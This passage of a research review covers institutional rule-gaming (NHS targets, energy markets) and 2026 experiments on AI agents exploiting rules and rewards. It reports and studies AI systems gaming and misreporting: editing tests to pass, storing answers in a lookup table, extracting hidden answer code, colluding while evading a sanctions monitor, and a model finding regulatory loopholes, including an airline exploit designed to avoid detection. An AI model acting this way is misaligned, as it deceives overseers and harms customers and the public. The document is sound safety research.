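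Managers exploited both weaknesses. A third of ambulance services altered their recorded response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours, and others brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured performance. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, so some put the trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. Auditors also found that nine NHS organisations had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

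Nobody has calculated the total harm, but some of it was severe. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

The reported improvements were large. The share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for a planned admission in England had waited more than a year. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

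Some of this improvement was probably real. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of A&E patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said this had happened to them. The gap suggests that the official figures overstated performance, but the survey figure had also risen, from 69% two years earlier. Bevan and Hood say they do not know how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Nicholas Timmins, in a passage quoted by LSE, had no doubt that the targets worked and wrote that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

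The star ratings ended with a fifth and final set in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*), but the conditions for gaming remained. Bevan and Hood expected the new system to make gaming harder to discover, because it relied on self-assessment and readily available data instead of site visits.

### Small errors, large losses

| | JPMorgan's first bidding strategy | Balancer | NHS targets |
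|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | Up to about $125,000 profit per unit on a sample day | Less than one tiny unit per rounding | Whole areas of care left out |
| Loss | $34.6 million in top-ups for two units | Over $100 million | Unknown, including 25 patients' sight |
| Speed | Six months | About 30 to 60 minutes | Years |
| Reversal | FERC recovered alleged profits in 2013 | Partial, by partners and friendly hackers | Ratings could change, lost sight could not return |

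The smallest error caused the largest measured loss. The loss from JPMorgan's strategy grew roughly in proportion to the number of days the bank used it, so each day of earlier detection would have saved money. California ISO noticed the bids after about four months, soon enough to prevent most of the projected profits. The attack on Balancer was over too quickly for a regulator to respond.

California also had a regulator that could identify the company, examine its records and order it to pay. Balancer's partners could recover money only where they controlled a token or a network. NHS officials could correct a false waiting list, but no court or regulator could restore the eye patients' sight.

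### Why most flawed institutions keep working

These cases are a biased sample, because they are famous for going badly wrong and investigators seldom write reports about loopholes that nobody uses. Even in these cases, some attempts earned little. Enron planned to create congestion on one line and then get paid for relieving it. Only about 0.5% of the $34 million it earned from its rights on that line came from hours when it could have done this, although its false schedules may have added up to $3.2 million in other ways. JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day on a strategy in the Midwest because the software there blocked the top-ups. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, investigators caught a minority of NHS organisations, between 7% and 33%, gaming the targets.

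The sample may also leave out exploits that nobody detected. Five of the nine altered waiting lists became known only after pressure from outsiders. The cases therefore show how much damage a design error can do, but not how often such errors cause damage.

Several things might explain why known flaws usually do limited damage.

The skill and time needed to find an exploit help protect institutions. JPMorgan's staff spent eight months on losing bids before they found one that made money. In the Los Angeles Times' *Paper Trail Points to Roots of Energy Crisis*, David Freeman, a Los Angeles official, recalled Enron's chairman telling him that California's policies did not matter because Enron had "smart guys" who would always find a way to make money. Most organisations do not employ such people to study every rule. An AI agent could make this kind of search much easier, and its operator could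 run thousands of copies at once, so this is probably the protection that would weaken most.

**Norms.** Bevan and Hood divide health-service providers into "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who do not hide them; "reactive gamers", who share the system's goals but cheat when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who do not share those goals. A London hospital behaved like a saint in 2000, when it suspended its own heart and lung transplants after two series of bad results. But norms can weaken because honest managers learn that not gaming puts them at a disadvantage. An AI agent may have no such scruples unless it acquired them in training.

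A company that expects to trade for decades has reason to protect its reputation by avoiding scandal. JPMorgan still started new strategies while under investigation, so concern for reputation does not always deter even people. Like a penalty, it may deter an AI agent even less if the agent can return under another name.

**Execution was slow.** Traders submitted day-ahead bids once a day, and hospital managers had to reorganise staff and patients, which left time for somebody to notice. Software agents can act in seconds unless the environment makes them wait. The attack on Balancer showed that software can act this fast even without AI.

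Regulators can change a rule, cancel a payment or order a refund after the fact. These corrections work if records are reliable, somebody identifiable has the money to pay, and money can repair the harm. For an AI agent, the payer would have to be its operator. Correction may still work well when an agent issues refunds through a company's own accounts, since the company can trace and cancel them, but it would work badly when an agent sends money where the company can't recover it or causes an injury.

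Balancer's pools had few of these protections, because trades settled within minutes and no regulator could simply order the money back. California and the NHS had more, and both kept running for years with larger errors. Three institutions are too few to prove that the protections kept them running, but a rule that has worked for people for decades may have relied on such protections. If it did, giving the same rule to AI agents would remove part of what made it work.

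## Do rules and sanctions hold against AI agents in experiments?

Three experiments from 2026 suggest that sanctions can curb misconduct by AI agents when the designers have described it and can detect it, but a model trained to score highly keeps finding gaps nobody described. The clearest success comes from Pierucci and colleagues, who tested their own proposal on pairs of AI agents running competing firms.

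### Two firms that can stop competing

The game is a version of Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each run a firm that can make products A and B. In every round, each agent decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

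The firms collude if they divide the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival. Pierucci and colleagues set out to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which a product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' total output of it. With that formula, the possible outcomes include these:

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Each firm's output of the other product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
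|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Divided market | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| Both firms make a quarter less of everything than under competition | 35 | 20 | $72.50 | $1,588 |

The agents cannot send each other messages. They see up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes for themselves. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit and don't mention collusion. Lin and colleagues had found that agents with these costs divided the market anyway, in all ten reported runs.

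Pierucci and colleagues compared three regimes:

- *Ungoverned*: the agents have no rules beyond those of the market.
- *Constitutional*: each agent's prompt contains a notice that prohibits collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It says that someone may be monitoring decisions, but nothing happens to an agent that ignores it.
- *Institutional*: a program checks the public results of each round and imposes sanctions.

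The program checks for four signs of collusion: both firms changing their output in the same direction at once, the two firms' output staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. As in the original proposal, the sanctions escalate from a warning to fines and then to suspension from the market, which here lasts several rounds. The fines in this experiment rise from 35% to 75% to 100% of a round's profit. Every round, each agent receives a notice with both firms' standing and advice on how to improve its own.

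The fines are large compared with the gains. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, and a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Assuming each fine covers one round of collusion, the fines would deter a risk-neutral firm if the program detected more than about 56% of such rounds. The condition Pierucci and colleagues use in the experiment includes the probability of detection, which their original formula left out.

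### Sanctions worked where a written ban did not

The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which gives six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

Pierucci and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion, such as a fully divided market). The grade depends on how much one firm dominated each product and how much each firm specialised, compared with what competition would produce.

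| | Ungoverned | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the mean grade in all six pairings. A test that treats each pairing as one observation gives a p-value of 0.03, the lowest possible with six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean grade from 3.2 to 2.4 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

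Knowing about the sanctions did not make most agents comply from the start. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The sanctions therefore probably worked more by correcting firms than by deterring them.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. Firms under review received a notice with the instruction to "diversify across commodities", which lowers the grade. An agent might follow that instruction even without a fine. The written ban gave no such feedback, so comparing the three regimes cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

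### Collusion that the grade would miss

The program punishes firms for dominating a product or specialising in one, and the grade measures the same two things. A lower grade therefore shows that the agents changed the behaviour the program monitored, but not that customers paid less.

The last row of the table of outcomes shows how firms could raise the price without changing the grade. If both firms make a quarter less of each product than they would under competition, each firm's share of each product stays the same, and so does its degree of specialisation. The run would get a grade of 0, although the price would be higher than in a divided market. The program might detect the cut if both firms made it in the same round, but they could make it gradually.

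Nothing in the results suggests that the agents did this. Total profits were 16% lower with sanctions than without rules, although fines account for part of the difference. Prices would be more direct evidence than profits. Pierucci and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds "may be Goodharted" and recommend testing such institutions for loopholes.

### A solver and an auditor that learn together

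In the Cournot experiment, nobody trained the agents during the game, so they could adapt only by reading the market history and their own notes. Agarwal and colleagues did train their agents, which were two copies of a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver reads a programming problem and either writes a program or declines. The auditor reads the program and can write one test that it predicts the program will fail. A computer then runs the program on trusted tests to determine whether it is correct.

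Agarwal and colleagues first put a value on each outcome:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed by the auditor | −1.0 |

These values represent what people want and are separate from the rewards used in training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, checks the outcomes against the table of values, and then picks again. It does this 80 times.

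Agarwal and colleagues count a wrong program as a hallucination, and measure hallucinations as a share of all answers, including refusals. On problems held back from training, the adaptive system's rate fell from 62% to 29%. Three comparison systems with fixed rewards ended between 60% and 62%, so the adaptive system's final rate was 52% lower than the best of theirs. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, its rate was 57%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for a system with a fixed reward for correct programs.

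The solver achieved part of this reduction by declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, it was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer problems overall than the system with the fixed reward for correct programs. According to the table of values, its results there were also worse than the original model's before this training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to LiveCodeBench's different mix of easy and hard problems, which would require a different balance between answering and declining.

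An AI agent can also exploit a reward for declining. Agarwal and colleagues meant such a reward to discourage guessing, but it also rewarded the solver for not trying. When they trained the solver without an auditor, it ended up declining almost everything.

The table of values also seems to contain a design error. Agarwal and colleagues say they prefer declining over a wrong attempt, but the table assigns 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 to declining. If the auditor caught more than about 73% of wrong programs, a wrong attempt would be worth more on average than declining. A controller that searched hard enough for high values might then favour rewards that encourage wrong programs that are easy to catch.

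### When nobody can be sure who is right

The result depends on the checks being nearly always correct. For most tasks other than coding, Agarwal and colleagues would rely on methods such as a debate between models, which can reach the wrong verdict.

Mistaken verdicts weaken deterrence in the same way that missed detection does. In the earlier example of this game, checking just over 40% of answers was enough to deter the solver. If checks miss a fifth of misbehaviour, the auditor has to send more than 50% for checking. If the solver learns to make only the kinds of mistake that the checks miss, no amount of checking will deter it. The coding experiment could hardly reveal this problem, because tests settled every case.

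The evidence is also thin. Agarwal and colleagues trained each system only once, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance. They describe the experiment as an initial test.

### Real regulations with the amendments removed

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to do well under much richer rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems, of which 32 come from real regulations on matters such as share trading by company insiders, drug patents and airline tickets. People had found loopholes in each of these regulations, and the authorities had later amended the rules to close them. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments to see whether the model would find the same loopholes. Another 20 systems contain loopholes that they planted, and the last 20 are the same systems retold in invented worlds, such as a school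 of magic.

Training works as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, its role, the scoring system and any patches so far. Its task is to score highly, and nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary language.
3. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list or the formulas behind the consequences.
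4. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those that earned the most. For each successful exploit, Gemini writes a patch, which joins the rules for the next round.

After ten rounds, the model has written 60 plans for each rule system. Liu and colleagues let three methods that involve no training write the same number. Best-of-n sampling writes all 60 at once without seeing any patches. Repeated prompting shows the untrained model the growing list of patches. Evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans.

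The methods were scored on recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of the missing amendments for which at least one plan exploited the loophole the amendment closed. *Precision* is the share of exploits found that matched one of the amendments. The table gives both measures for the real regulations, but only recall for the other two groups.

| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
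|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best on real regulations, but the untrained model found more than half the loopholes just by writing 60 plans. If a typical regulation has ten amendments, as the airline one does, training helped the model find less than one extra loophole per regulation. Training made a bigger difference to the size of the gains in at least one case, a simulation of social media, where the trained model's best score was about 25 times the best from repeated prompting.

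In the other two groups, evolutionary search did slightly better than training on planted loopholes, and best-of-n sampling did better by more than eight points in the invented worlds. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these systems is built around a planted loophole, so a search has less left to discover once it finds that loophole. They also report that a model trained only on real regulations did over 15 points better on both groups than models trained directly on those groups, so it had probably learned something about exploiting rules in general.

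### Did the model remember the loopholes?

The loopholes in real regulations are public knowledge, so the model's training data may have included them. In the drug-patent system, its first exploits matched reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and later ones matched proposals that the US Congress had not passed. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the search can find loopholes before legislation addresses them, but a model trained on text about the reforms and proposals might produce the same sequence. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all the results, because every method still found more than half the loopholes in the invented worlds.

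The scoring may also be generous, because a plan that combines many ideas can match many amendments without showing that each idea would work. On average, the trained model's first successful plan alone matched 44% of the amendments to a regulation. One airline plan, which matched nine out of ten, proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings.

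The advice about frequent-flyer accounts makes it harder for the airline to identify the traveller, so the plan reduces the chance of detection as well as the fare.

### Larger penalties changed little

Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring systems by factors ranging from 0 to 20 and left the rewards unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but recall stayed roughly the same. Even with penalties 20 times as large, the model found most of the historical loopholes.

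This is probably because the penalties apply to particular bad outcomes, such as the loss of 100 points when a platform suspends an account. Raising that penalty to 2,000 points doesn't lower the score for an exploit that never leads to a suspension.

Common ways of restraining the training did not help much either. In three of the real regulations, recall averaged 70% without restraint. Making the model's choice of words less random lowered recall to 57%, the largest reduction. Penalties on KL divergence from the original model left recall between 67% and 73%.

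### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 rounds in five of the real regulations. The model found as few as 12 distinct loopholes, in rules that limit basketball teams' spending on salaries, and as many as 65, in the rules for airline tickets. By the end, each system had between 12 and 58 patches.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
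|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salaries | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The patches limited the damage. No system's best score came after round 50, and most scores later declined. But the patches did not stop the discovery of exploits. Liu and colleagues found that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without removing the mechanism behind it. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model kept the same basic scheme and adapted it to the wording of each new patch.

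The results of the last round are more encouraging, however. No plans passed in four of the systems, and 17% passed in the fifth, which would be one plan out of six. The accumulated patches may therefore have blocked nearly every plan the model was still producing, although six plans per system are too few to be sure. The experiment also did not measure how much legitimate business the patches would block. A rule system with 58 extra prohibitions might stop a good deal of it along with most exploits.

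### Other models, and a model judging itself

The same training on four other models, with 4 to 26 billion parameters, gave recall of 46% to 52% on the real regulations, so the behaviour is not peculiar to one model. It is unclear whether training helped these four, because Liu and colleagues tested methods without training only on the main model, which reached 54% recall with them.

A system's own judgement was a weak safeguard. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the exploits it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was better at recognising exploits with an obvious legal or ethical side, and worse at recognising those that depended on vague procedures or on how several institutions interact. The model often refused when asked outright to hack a rule system, but almost never when asked to score highly.

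### How far to trust the simulation

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the institutions, wrote the patches and judged whether exploits matched real amendments, so if it misunderstood a regulation, the mistake could affect both training and evaluation. Liu and colleagues checked some of its work against human judgement. Its judgements agreed with people's on 93 of 100 matches, and people accepted about 90% of its readings of the plans when it acted as the simulator.

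The model might also have been exploiting the simulator instead of the regulations. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is some evidence that it wasn't exploiting the simulator, but training can push a model towards plans that a simulator overrates even if the model cannot identify them when asked.

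Nobody carried out any of the plans, and real courts and officials might have stopped some of them. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic harm. They did not test closed frontier models or agents that can use tools, which might do better or worse.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so a framework can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Pierucci and colleagues measured how often agents committed a kind of misconduct that the researchers had specified in advance, and each agent could only choose two quantities. Liu and colleagues let the model propose anything and measured whether it could find gaps in the rules.

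In both cases, the enforced rules also changed the behaviour they covered. Enforcement of the patches in the simulated regulations was close to certain, because a plan that the simulator judged to violate one earned nothing, and the model responded by looking for plans that complied with the patches as written. The firms likewise responded to penalties for behaviour that a program could detect. The written ban in the Cournot game carried no penalty and did not reliably change behaviour.

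The other important difference is that Pierucci and colleagues did not train their agents to earn more under the sanctions. They adjusted the sanctions in trial runs before the main experiment, keeping the versions that reduced severe collusion, but the agents could search for ways round them only during a game. The notices named the kinds of behaviour under review without giving the exact thresholds, so an agent would have needed trial and error to learn how much collusion would escape sanctions.

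The low rate of severe collusion is therefore evidence about how agents first respond to sanctions. It may be a fair guide to how agents behave when people deploy them without further training, at least for a while. But best-of-n sampling found more than half the historical loopholes without further training of the model, so skipping that training offers little protection if an operator can generate many plans and pick the most profitable.

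Pierucci and colleagues suggest that future work train agents on profit minus penalties, in the hope that the agents would learn to comply. Whether they complied would depend on what the program failed to detect. An agent trained this way would earn $1,444 a round by competing, but $1,588 if both firms made a quarter less of every product and the program missed it.

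## Does exploitation grow with training pressure and with capability?

Training a system harder on a flawed reward often makes it exploit the flaw more, if the exploit comes up during training. A more capable system may exploit the flaw more or less, because it is more likely both to find the flaw and to be able to complete the task without exploiting it. The effects of training and capability are easy to confuse because training also makes a system more capable.

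### A formula for the rise and fall

To study the effect of training pressure, researchers need a true reward that they can measure cheaply. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices between pairs of answers, usually from 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

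The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β the later losses, and both can depend on the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train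 on preferences without a separate reward model.

How far a developer can usefully push depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad and colleagues find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the cap on KL divergence. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. To double the useful divergence, a developer would have to square the amount of data, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million, and the gain would rise by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

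### Sudden shifts in behaviour

When true reward follows a smooth curve, its peak is somewhat predictable, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where it fell with almost no warning. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. With five of the nine, more powerful agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop came with an abrupt change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

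In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small models let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which raised the average speed and left its passengers stuck. For example, if 20 cars are on the motorway and letting one more join slows everyone to 25 metres per second, stopping that car might let the others travel at 30, which raises the average across all 21 to 28.6.

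Pan and colleagues found these shifts by increasing model size, so the shifts are evidence about capability as well as training pressure. In the video game experiment where they varied only the length of training, true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

### Language models that settle for a loop

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated this kind of test with language models. They used text versions of simple grid puzzles, each with a reward the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers intended. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one tile.

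The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden rewards. After training, the two largest earned about 22 observed points in Boat Race by going back and forth, but their hidden score was near zero. In another puzzle, where taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed points and 25 hidden ones. Training had therefore improved the model's performance on the designers' intended goal in that puzzle, but by less than the observed reward suggested.

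Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps in Boat Race would earn about 50 observed points, more than twice as many as the loop. The models found the loop early and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. The result therefore did not come from too strong a search, and a broader search might have narrowed the gap in this puzzle.

### Training amplifies what the model already tries

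An exploit can also go unused in training because the model never tries it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle where they must combine numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. Because the model can edit both, it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. Simple arithmetic is enough to check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

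When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then started again with models that had not cheated, and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. After this training the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate to over 96% in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed close to zero.

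Fewer than 200 examples can therefore determine whether the same amount of training pressure produces almost no exploitation or almost nothing but exploitation. A test before reinforcement learning would probably not have revealed the difference.

The exploitation also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests visible to the model, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3% to 38% over the whole process. The model now copied expected answers into its code instead of disabling the test.

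### The position of the flaw matters more than the distance

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of applying pressure: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. For any policy π, the paper defines the *proxy gap* as

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

where Ĵ is the average proxy reward and J the average true reward. The gap can widen while both rewards improve, as in the supervisor puzzle, so Wahi advises reporting the two separately as well.

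If the errors on single outputs all lie within a range of width M, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the original can change the gap by at most M√(K/2). The actual change may be smaller, depending on the direction in which the policy moves. In one of Wahi's examples, a policy 0.28 nats from the original has a gap of 0.15, while another only 0.013 nats away has a gap of 0.40 because it moved towards the error.

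Another example has five possible outputs and two flawed proxies. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the commonest output, which is worthless. Best-of-n sampling then gives these average true rewards:

| Candidates | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates the commonest output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
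| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The first column rises and falls as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the second, even the lightest pressure does harm.

The example is only arithmetic, but Wahi also reports a real case in which a revised prompt exploited an AI judge. The prompt raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's task was to identify defects, and it became no more precise at doing so.

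### Do larger models exploit more?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out to explain why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". They argue that a reward compresses many human aims into one number, so good work and a cheap imitation can earn the same score. A more capable model is then better at finding the imitation. (They also define the proxy gap, but with the opposite sign to Wahi's.)

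Experiments with models of different sizes do not consistently show that exploitation grows with capability. Pan and colleagues' larger models exploited more. However, Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and that the difference between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. In the arithmetic puzzle, small models that had imitated the cheating examples mostly cheated less than the larger ones, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly cheated at all.

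Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the models' prior training. Pan and colleagues' agents had none and learned about their task only through the reward, so extra capacity could not help them infer what the designers intended. A language model can often infer this from its instructions and the text it was trained on.

### SpecBench: passing the tests without building the program

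*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in long programming jobs. It gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times. A second set of tests stayed hidden until the end.

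The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, and for every task a reference program passes both sets. The gap is

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

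so a program that passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores because they passed more held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at inferring the design that the specification implies. But even the strongest models had gaps. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods the researchers tried.

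The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The framework probably contributed to this growth, because the longest tasks had about nine times as much code as the shortest but almost the same number of visible tests (an average of 54, compared with 53). Features can also combine in many more ways as their number grows, from 45 pairs for ten features to 1,225 for 50.

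More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out test scores, and the worst gaps often grew. In the clearest example, the Codex agent had to write a C compiler. It first produced a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the search, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method selected for the visible score, so it chose the table.

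Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. These failures had more than one cause. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do most of the missing work once the tests rewarded it. On the C compiler, the same change increased the gap by 25 points, probably because the combinations were too hard for the agent.

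SpecBench therefore measures the total shortfall hidden by a good visible score, without separating cheating from lack of effort or ability. Customers need to know this total, but it's a poor guide to whether stronger models are more inclined to cheat.

### How METR counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked more directly at cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

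METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. The estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

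METR usually counts runs that end in cheating as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But a run that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so this rule may underestimate Sol, and counting the runs as successes may greatly overestimate it. The test also provides little evidence about very long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

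METR nevertheless believes that Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of other results that OpenAI shared. If so, capability alone probably does not explain why Sol cheated more than they did. Its training may have made cheating more likely, and METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

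### Smaller gaps and more cheating

The results from SpecBench and METR are compatible, because a more capable model can have a smaller gap and still cheat more often. Suppose two models each submit 100 programs, and all of them pass the visible tests:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 40 | 80 |
| Honest attempt, but fails the held-out tests | 58 | 5 |
| Deliberate exploit, fails the held-out tests | 2 | 15 |
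| Gap | 60 points | 20 points |

In this invented case, the stronger model cheats more than seven times as often, but its gap is a third as large because its honest work has improved by more than its cheating has increased. A customer would prefer the stronger model on average, but a designer who relies on the framework alone has reason to worry about the 15 exploits, since they may be harder to foresee than unfinished work.

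A better grasp of the intended outcome helps only if the model acts on it, and Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles show how hard it is to tell whether it does. Without being told the aim of Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more observed reward than a model that looped. Its result therefore doesn't show whether it would pursue the intended outcome at the expense of reward. In another puzzle, it scored well on the hidden measure of whether an agent accepts being switched off, but only because it misidentified the switch as an object to collect.

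### Measurements that would separate the effects

To separate the effects of training pressure and capability, researchers could train models of different sizes from one family on the same flawed reward, each for several lengths of time, and record the true reward throughout. They would also need to match how often each model tries the exploit before training, because this rate mattered so much in the arithmetic puzzle.

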